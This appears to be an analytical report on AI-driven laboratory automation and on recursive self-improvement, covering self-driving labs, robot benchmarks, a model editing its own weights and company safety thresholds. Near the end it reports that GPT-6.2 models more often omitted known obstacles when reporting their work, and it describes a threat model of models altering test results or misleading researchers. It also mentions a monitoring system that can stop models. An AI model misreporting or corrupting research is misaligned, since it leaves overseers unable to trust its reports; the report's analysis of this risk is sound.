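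A common method for such choices is Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, and for every untested recipe *x* the model gives a predicted result *μ*(*x*) and an uncertainty *σ*(*x*). One simple rule is to test the recipe with the highest value of

*μ*(*x*) + *κσ*(*x*)

where *κ* sets how much the software favours recipes it knows little about. Suppose recipe A has a predicted brightness of 80 with an uncertainty of 2, and recipe B has 70 with an uncertainty of 10. With *κ* = 2 they score 84 and 90, so the laboratory tests B, even though A is the better guess.

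This software is cheap and needs few experiments, but it can search only the ingredients and ranges people give it. A language model can read papers, suggest an ingredient that is not on the list, write code for an instrument and explain an odd result. It is less clear that a language model is better than this software at choosing which values to test within those ranges.

### Coscientist and the A-Lab

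Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, was one of two systems from 2023 that drew wide attention to the field. It appeared in *Nature* that December, as R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* notes. It used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and write the code for a liquid-handling robot. In its best-known test, it planned and ran two standard reactions that join carbon-based molecules, while people moved the plates by hand. That put it at levels 1 and 2, with part of level 3.

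The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, worked at levels 3 and 4. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays, and its software revised recipes that failed. Its makers reported that in 17 days it produced 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop disputed that any of the compounds were new. They argued that the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable and that many of the products were probably known compounds. The software had predicted crystals in which each metal occupies its own fixed positions, but in the known versions the metals share positions at random. The two can be hard to tell apart by X-ray. *Nature* later published a correction. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* concludes from the episode that people still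 have to verify and interpret the results.

The dispute concerned the measurement step, where errors are especially harmful. If the software wrongly records a product as a success, it will choose its next recipes based on that error, and a faster laboratory will only repeat the error sooner.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The most detailed public account of a language model working at level 4 comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to make protein without living cells. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it a mixture has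 made.

GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, with room for 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. It wrote each plate as a data file that listed the volume of every ingredient. A checking program rejected designs the machines could not carry out, and Ginkgo's software turned the rest into machine runs. Robots filled the wells, usually left them for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates. The project went through six rounds in six months:

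| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started from general knowledge, with no results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract, internet access, analysis tools, and the paper that described the previous record |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little; the approach was similar to round 3 |
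| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria for grading GPT-5's reasoning |

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures for these 480 plates, although their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates for the six rounds, but the technical report gives those figures as totals for the whole project.

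The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory had set that record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

The 40 per cent cost reduction reflects more than GPT-5's skill. After round 2, just before the largest jump in performance, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract, and GPT-5 received the record-holders' paper. The $698 is the earlier team's published figure, so the comparison is between results from two laboratories. People also tested the winning mixtures by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen raises the yield. In the robots' small wells, the $422 mixture made 0.29 grams per litre, only slightly more than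 the previous record's figure of about 0.25. Another mixture, at $430 a gram, made 0.72 there, though its results varied widely.

There is some evidence that GPT-5 contributed real chemical knowledge. Before it had seen the paper, it suggested cheaper building blocks for RNA, which turned out to be central to the earlier record. One could test how much this knowledge helped by giving ordinary optimisation software the same plates and improved ingredients.

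Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only two sugars and produced no protein. This error rate covers only designs that had passed the checking program. GPT-5 had to generate twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed the check.

GPT-5 did not work at level 2, because Ginkgo's staff wrote every machine protocol and deliberately restricted the model to choosing mixtures. They also prepared and loaded the materials. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. One of them is that the recipe is narrow. When the team used one of the top mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six reached a level that a standard laboratory test could detect.

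### Writing the machines' instructions

Several systems from 2026 do the work that Ginkgo's staff kept for themselves. In AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a chemist describes an experiment in ordinary language and a model writes the instructions for a robot called Big Kahuna. The model checks its draft against a list covering units, timing and transfers between plates, and a person reviews the result before the robot starts.

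The researchers tested 20 versions of AutoLabs on five experiments. R&D World reports that instructions from the final version loaded onto the robot every time for four of the experiments, and usually for the fifth. The robot could fully carry out only two of the five. Loading shows that the robot accepts the instructions, which is a much weaker test than completing the experiment. AutoLabs therefore works at level 2, on one type of robot.

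ProtoPilot addresses the same conversion in biology. Jiang et al. (2026) built a test of 294 tasks from 98 expert protocols and scored the results against experts' criteria, by whether the device could execute the commands, and through real experiments. All three are needed, because a biologically sound protocol can still require a volume that the robot cannot measure.

AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, covers more of the work than any of these. According to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, its agents divide up the literature search, the choice of chemicals, the order of steps, the code for the machines and the analysis, and adjust later steps based on the results. The system coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument. In its main demonstration, it used 11,382 machine operations to write digital data into DNA, store the DNA,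 read it back and recover the data without error.

That is level 3 on an unusually long process, and it includes levels 1 and 2 and some of level 4. If one failed operation ruined the run, each operation could fail at most about once in 16,400 times for the run to have an even chance of success, or about once in 108,000 times for a 90 per cent chance. The real requirement is looser because DNA storage usually includes spare copies of the data and a system can repeat a failed step. People still refilled the chemicals and maintained the machines. The system also predates the models of late 2026, since *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version in July 2025.

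### The enzyme that two groups claimed

AI systems can contribute to biology at level 1 without operating laboratory equipment, and the most disputed discovery of 2026 was an example. On 23 September Anthropic announced that its agents had found a new enzyme system, which it named ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and selected 20 enzymes for closer study. One agent found short DNA repeats beside two genes, an arrangement that resembles the CRISPR system used in gene editing. Human scientists did all the experiments.

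Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years without publishing their work. He said they had regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts for the last three of those years, and had shared key findings with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts.

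Both accounts could be true, since two groups often find the same thing independently. Amodei mentioned a Stanford team that had described a similar but distinct system. If Anthropic's account is right, the agents found a promising pattern on their own, though someone else had found it first. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the agents may have repeated something the model had already learned. Outsiders cannot tell which is right without the training data and the exact prompts.

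The finding's importance is also uncertain, because nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are interesting but do not demonstrate gene editing (Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

### Language models at the controls of a robot

To reach level 5, an AI system has to handle objects that nobody has arranged for a machine. General models made surprising progress at this in the autumn of 2026. Earlier language models gave a robot high-level instructions and left the movements to a specialised model. GPT-6 Astra can itself specify the gripper's positions.

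RoboDojo tests this kind of control on a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, higher than most systems built specifically for robots. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 per cent.

The average score doesn't show which skills the models have. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined Astra's results on RoboDojo's 42 tasks. Astra did very well on mentally difficult tasks, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised models did better. Laboratory technicians spend much of the day putting tubes into racks, so Fable 5.2's higher score matters for laboratories only to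 the extent that it comes from the precise tasks.

Artificial Analysis published a second test, AA-Robotics-Sim, on 25 November. A model writes code to direct a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks, after five practice runs at each. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 points out of 100, followed by Fable 5.2 with 57.5, while GPT-6 Astra had 46.1. The scores include partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

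In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine models steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse but were poor at picking things up. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. They shelved boxes only by squeezing them between the robot's palms. In a separate trial with a dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had information that it was fragile.

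### From the simulator to the bench

A high score in a simulator may not carry over to a real bench. A simulator has to approximate friction, soft plastic and the way a tube turns slightly in a gripper, and liquids are even harder to simulate. Developers may also train a robot model on images from the same simulator they test it in. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* warns that success then shows only that the model has memorised the set-up. The makers of one walking robot found that it could cross almost any floor except a thick, high-friction carpet.

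Real trials are more convincing, but they are slow, so there are few of them. Robocurve had Astra use physical arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at a median of 16.6 minutes. With software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, at a median of 4 minutes, and the model cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Better software around the same model can therefore remove much of the delay, although four minutes is still slow for this task. With only ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improved success rate extends down to 69 per cent.

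In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both a robot's reasoning and its movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton objects that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in November, concludes that general-purpose robots are still a long way off. But a laboratory robot doesn't need to be as capable as a household one, since it can stay in one place, work slowly and use standard-sized containers.

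### Skill, time and faults

Laboratory work takes manual skill as well as knowledge. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025. Still, good written advice clearly did not make up for the novices' lack of manual skill. A robot instructed by a language model has the same problem if it cannot grip, pour and pipette well.

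Another obstacle is that most instruments cannot communicate with each other. Anthropic and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute, began developing a shared format through which agents can operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robot arms. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) claims that the format cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and that agents can sometimes recover from hardware errors. If outside laboratories confirm these claims, the format would remove much of the specialist work at level 2. It does not help with older instruments that have only buttons and a display.

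Connected machines still have to produce reliable measurements. Medra, a company that runs an automated laboratory in San Francisco, says that developing an assay, the test that measures what an experiment has done, often takes months. Ginkgo's project also needed this work. In its round 0 notes, GPT-5 flagged large differences between copies of the same mixture, more than 40 per cent in some cases. Staff found the cause by testing the ingredients by hand. They changed solutions that were forming solids or were hard to dispense accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent.

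Contamination is harder to notice because a culture with a few stray bacteria looks normal at first. The robot may have spread them to other plates by the time the growth curves look wrong. An experienced technician uses clues that no instrument records, such as a smell or the memory that somebody left a lid open.

Biology experiments also take time that better models can't save. At 20 hours per reaction, a laboratory can complete at most 36 rounds in a 30-day month if each round depends on the one before. PoLARIS, at its average of six minutes per experiment, could complete 7,200. Biologists can compensate by running thousands of wells at once, as Ginkgo did, but this only increases the number of results per round. Self-driving laboratories should therefore advance fastest in chemistry and materials science, where a reaction may take minutes and an instrument can measure the product immediately.

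### Indicators of laboratory control

The clearest sign of progress at level 4 would be a language model regularly outperforming both standard optimisation software and an experienced scientist under equal conditions. An evaluator would give all three the same automated laboratory, ingredients and number of experiments, on several problems the model's developers had not chosen. If the model regularly did better, its judgement would have to be the reason. An independent laboratory should then repeat the best results, and people should check by other methods that the products are what the software recorded.

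For level 3, laboratories could publish how many times people intervene per thousand machine operations, and why. Refilling a bottle is a routine intervention that a better machine could do. Restarting a run because the software misread a result is more serious. The milestone would be close if several laboratories ran for a month with only routine interventions while their experiments changed from week to week.

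A test for Level 5 should include planted faults. Evaluators could put an AI system in charge of an unfamiliar laboratory and then empty a bottle, swap two labels, bend a pipette tip and contaminate one plate. The system would have to notice each fault, work out which results it had spoiled and repeat only the affected experiments. An earlier sign would be robots that pipette, cap tubes and load a centrifuge on real benches about as reliably as a technician over several hundred trials.

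Disputes at level 1, such as the one over the enzyme, would be easier to settle if companies kept dated records of prompts, agents' work and training data, and let an outside auditor examine them. The strongest evidence would be a hypothesis that an AI system registered publicly before anyone tested it, and that other laboratories then confirmed.

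## What counts as recursive self-improvement

The fifth milestone requires AI systems to develop better AI systems, which then develop better ones still. Whether anyone had reached it by late 2026 depends on how much human work the definition allows. AI systems were already writing code and running experiments for the companies that made them, but nobody had publicly shown an AI system developing its own successor without human help.

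The idea is almost as old as the computer. In 1947 Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society that a machine could learn from experience if it could alter its own instructions. He added that this "of course does not get us very far" (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026).

The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, went much further in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided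 it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's first step follows from his definition, but the explosion also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, to keep the process going. Good also started from a machine that is better than people at everything. The AI systems of 2026 were better than people at some parts of AI research and worse at others, so they could help develop their successors long before they were ultraintelligent.

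### One term, several meanings

In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that researchers who use AI to speed up AI research already have a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that this isn't the same as a system updating its own code autonomously. Two months earlier, OpenAI's safety rules had equated recursive self-improvement (RSI) with fully automated AI research. The projects RSI-Dojo and RSI-Prime use the term in their names, although their agents improved smaller models rather than themselves. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) envision a model that keeps improving itself throughout its life without a larger model, a harness or separate training.

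On Altman's usage, recursive self-improvement had begun by 2025. On the strictest usage, nobody had shown it by the end of 2026. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the work AI systems do, which gives five grades:

| Grade | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Help with some of the tasks in building AI | Most of the work |
| Directed work | Carry out most of the tasks | Assign the tasks and judge the results |
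| Whole projects | Take a research question to a finished result | Choose the questions and decide which results to use |
| Unaided succession | Develop a better successor from start to finish | None of the development |
| Acceleration | Make each new generation in less time than the last | Anything from most of the work to none |

Reaching one grade doesn't mean the next is close. AI may help with many tasks and still be unable to do most of them, because people hand over the easiest ones first. OpenAI's agents, for example, were much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them.

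An agent that does every assigned task well may still be unable to run a project. Running a project requires deciding what a surprising result means and what to try next, and a wrong decision can waste all the work that follows. In METR's November tests, models did badly on work that needs this kind of judgement.

Building a successor takes many projects that compete for the same computers. A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a full training run is too expensive to allow many mistakes. Companies may also keep people in charge as a precaution, so an AI system could be able to build its successor without ever having demonstrated it.

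Progress may not accelerate even if AI systems develop their successors without human help. An AI system might take 12 months to develop its successor, which then takes 14 months to develop the next one because the easy improvements are gone. People with good AI tools, on the other hand, might shorten the time between generations while still making all the important decisions. Acceleration is therefore separate from autonomy, and a company could achieve acceleration first.

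Measuring acceleration also requires comparing model generations that improve by the same amount. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, but that counts as a faster generation only if the improvement was as large as in earlier ones. Otherwise, the company has just split its progress into smaller releases.

### When a model writes most of the code

Two teams at an AI company could each truthfully report that a model writes 80 per cent of their code, yet differ in how much of the work it does. In the first team, an engineer specifies every function, reads the result and corrects it, so the AI only assists. In the second, an engineer describes an experiment and comes back to working code and a chart of the results, so the AI does most of the tasks under direction.

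The figure also leaves out the parts of AI research that aren't code, such as choosing data or deciding which experiments should get scarce computing time. It can rise without AI doing more useful work if the model writes 50 lines where a person would have written 20. Grading the company would require knowing who divides up the work and who notices when a result is wrong.

AI systems come closer to a self-improvement loop when they help train their successors. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to be trained with other models playing a significant role in supervision. Those models were still doing directed work if people chose the goal, the data and the design of the training run.

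### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, completed a self-improvement loop, though a very small one. People give it a program and an automatic test that scores the program. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

One of the programs was a kernel (a small program that performs one calculation on a chip) used in training Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve made it 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

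Gemini helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models, so the result fits a loose definition of recursive self-improvement. But people chose the kernel and wrote the test, so on the scale of grades this is directed work, done extremely well on a narrow problem. Faster training also doesn't by itself make a better model. If every generation cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 generations. The AlphaEvolve paper calls the gains moderate and says that each turn of the loop took months.

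### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026 Fan and colleagues reported on a system that sounds much more like Good's machine. They gave a language model access to its own weights, and it changed some of them and became more accurate. Training normally adjusts weights by calculating how a small change in each would affect the model's errors. The researchers blocked these calculations, so the model had to work out its edits by reasoning and testing.

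The model was the 27-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which anyone can download. In each session it could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times. One session went as follows:

1. **Diagnosis.** The model learned that 80.5 per cent of its practice answers in mathematics had hit the length limit, while 96 per cent of the finished ones were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it didn't know when to stop.
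2. **Measurement.** It compared its hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, for 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of room. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, *u*.
3. **Edit.** In two of its weight matrices it weakened whatever pointed in that direction by 5 per cent.
4. **Test.** It answered the same problems with and without the edit. Three tests favoured the edit, so the model submitted it.

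For a weight matrix *W*, and with *u* scaled to length 1, the edit is

*W* → *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

The model had first tried similar edits in later layers and dropped them when its tests showed they did harm. The edit it submitted raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. The gain is small and only just passes the usual test of significance (*p* = 0.038).

A second series of sessions produced larger gains. The researchers' software tested each edit once on reserved problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit. In eight sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The Rio Times lists the gains from those three as 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, the first of which was not significant. The best edit raised one internal setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. The *p*-value for its gain is below 0.00001, so luck in picking the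 best of eight sessions can't explain it.

At least part of that gain came from finishing more answers within the 16,384-token limit. In one case the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered, while the edited model solved the problem. This is a real improvement for users, but it may come mostly from less repetition rather than better reasoning. Running both versions with a much higher limit would help show which explanation is right.

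A similar experiment from the same month supports this reading. Takehi and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016 per cent of a much smaller model's weights, which raised the smaller model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. According to The Rio Times, Astra stopped that model from endlessly repeating itself but could not improve another small model that rarely did so.

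The sessions also did not build on each other, because each started from the original weights and each new edit replaced the previous one. The 6.6-point gain came from a single edit, found by a model with none of the earlier improvements. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use only rises over the eight sessions, and their results show this, but the procedure did not guarantee it, since a later edit with a smaller gain could have replaced a better one.

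For the process to be recursive, the edited model would have to run the next session and be better at finding edits. A model that finishes more mathematics problems might also be better at finding edits, but the experiment didn't test this. Fan and colleagues leave further rounds to future work. The Darwin Gödel Machine came closer to recursion because it kept building on its own changes, though it changed only its harness, not its weights.

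Fan and colleagues also claim that the ability emerges with scale, but the evidence for this is weaker. They report one session for each of three smaller models working on its own weights. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models damaged themselves by adding random noise to their weights. But under the same limit on answer length, the 27-billion-weight model didn't improve itself either. It withdrew its edit, which was better than submitting a harmful one.

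The same model did better at repairing deliberate damage. The researchers made a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5 per cent to zero. The undamaged model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, which alone would have restored accuracy to 55 per cent. But it also made 19 other changes, which together lowered the result to 33 per cent. This is good evidence that the model can diagnose a fault in a network, a useful research skill, but finding one very large fault is presumably much easier than improving a network that works.

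In each session the model completed a small project alone, from diagnosis to decision. People had chosen the goal, built the tools and written the rules. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November.

### Where the companies draw their lines

AI companies define self-improvement abilities in their safety rules because whether a model has them determines which precautions the companies take. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI Self-Improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

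The Critical level means a model can improve itself recursively, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is generational model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that pace, the step from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks. At the Critical level, the 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

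Anthropic's threshold is AI that can compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. Doubling the rate of progress is harder because researchers who work twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments.

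Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 separates speed from autonomy:

| Threshold | What has to be true | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher has the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Help |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a generation takes a fifth of the 2024 time | Autonomy or speed |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the 2018–2024 rate of progress | Speed |
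| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Autonomy |

A model that doubled the rate of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speedup. Anthropic's baseline is the average rate for 2018 to 2024, while OpenAI's is the rate in 2024. If progress in 2024 was already 1.5 times as fast as the 2018 to 2024 average, Anthropic's doubling requires progress only a third faster than in 2024.

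Speed thresholds are also hard to apply because a company may improve faster for other reasons, such as buying more computers or hiring more people. thezvi points out that a change in Anthropic's trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, might partly reflect the company catching up with OpenAI. Imitating a rival's known successes can be quicker than making new discoveries, whether or not AI does the work.

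Anthropic has admitted that such judgements are uncertain. Until February 2026 its rules contained a lower threshold for AI research, which it had described in 2025 as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, two weeks before replacing the whole policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

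### The decision on GPT-6.2 Astra

In July 2026, none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold and is the first model at that level that OpenAI has deployed externally. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the threshold earlier.

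The High grade requires only very good assistance. A company could reach it while its researchers still made every decision and did much of the work themselves. OpenAI has therefore not announced that recursive self-improvement has begun in its strict sense, which it reserves for the Critical grade.

thezvi reproduces the card's descriptions of the five tests behind the assessment:

| Test | What the model has to do |
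|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained language model at one task, within a fixed budget of time and computing |
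| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a machine-learning competition and predict unseen examples |

OpenAI calls the debugging and kernel tests "Initial Stage" evaluations and the other three "Secondary Stage". Together they cover much of a research engineer's job. KernelGen tests the skill AlphaEvolve used to speed up Gemini's training. NanoGPT is broader because a model can save time in many ways, such as changing the network's design, the data order or the training settings. In MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI ranks the model's predictions against reference solutions, so a program that runs but predicts poorly gets a low score.

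thezvi considers Astra's NanoGPT score a huge jump and a sign of how quickly AI can go from barely helping with a task to helping a lot. He thinks the five tests alone don't give a great picture but are good enough when combined with the company's internal experience with the model.

That experience matters because none of the tests directly measures the model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, which is what the High level describes. In every test, somebody else has chosen the problem, but a good assistant also has to notice when an experiment isn't worth running or a colleague has misread a result. thezvi also notes that Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, despite substantial differences on a number of other tests. An overall score would therefore have been a poor basis for putting one model at High and the other below it.

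The rating led OpenAI to take precautions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour and isolated its research environments better before using Astra more widely inside the company. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them.

OpenAI describes one danger in which a model corrupts research that later decisions depend on. The model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work may look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but if nobody notices, it could weaken the safety measures of future models. OpenAI found a mild form of this in its own tests, where both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An assistant that does this may speed up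 research but make its results less reliable.

### Indicators of a closed loop

The weight-editing experiment could provide an early indicator with little computing time, since its main sessions took a few hours each on a single processor. Researchers could let the edited model run the next session with its changes intact, and repeat this ten times. In a control series, each session would start from the original weights. If the edited models found better edits than the original did, and the gains lasted when answers had no tight length limit, the model would have improved its ability to improve itself.

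For whole projects, the best evidence would be a record of who made each decision. A company could give agents a set of research questions before anyone knew the answers, then publish every result, including failures, and every human intervention. The results would be stronger evidence if the company used them in its next model and they still worked at full scale.

Showing that an AI system can build a better successor without human help requires a stricter test. The system would receive a budget of computing time and be told to make a better model. An outside auditor would confirm that nobody supplied ideas, corrected errors or chose among several attempts. People could still review each step for safety, as Fan and colleagues recommend whenever a model creates a new version of itself, provided they only approved or rejected it. An independent evaluator would then compare the successor with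 the original on tests that neither model had seen.

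## How much of AI research AI already does

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at Anthropic and did a growing share of OpenAI's experimental work, while people still chose nearly all the research questions. An outside review concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI.

AI research automation, the share of AI development work that AI systems do, has no agreed measure. Companies count lines of code or the hours their agents run, and employees estimate in surveys how much more they get done. The resulting estimates of speed-up range from less than twofold to more than fiftyfold, mostly because they measure different things.

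### The six phases of AI research

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks, often using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. Its descriptions are too broad to show what AI does in an AI company. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore divides the work into six phases and more than 60 tasks. It rates AI's part in each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement).

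The last column of this table is a rough reading of what OpenAI and Anthropic have published and does not give Epoch AI's ratings.

| Phase | What it includes | AI's part in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Which projects to start, continue or drop, and which get computing time | Very small |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Can design experiments once someone has set the question |
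| Build | Code and datasets | Writes most of the code |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Good at monitoring runs, weaker at launching them |
| Analyse | Results, failures and other groups' work | Does much of the debugging, while people judge which results matter |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status reports | Growing |

OpenAI used these phases to sort the tokens that its researchers' coding agents produced. In January 2026, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

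Building is therefore the most automated phase, and deciding is the least automated. But token counts don't measure how much each phase matters, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and save a month of computing time. In earlier interviews with AI researchers, Epoch AI found that forming a hypothesis is quick and implementing it is slow, but that research depends on both. An AI system could therefore do the work that takes up most of a project's hours, while people still do the shorter work that determines whether the project succeeds.

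### What Anthropic has measured

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was a low single-digit percentage. The company counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. This method probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines come from automatic tools.

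The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that engineers now give Claude work that nobody would have done before. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend that long on it, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

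In a cleaner test of how well its models run experiments, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

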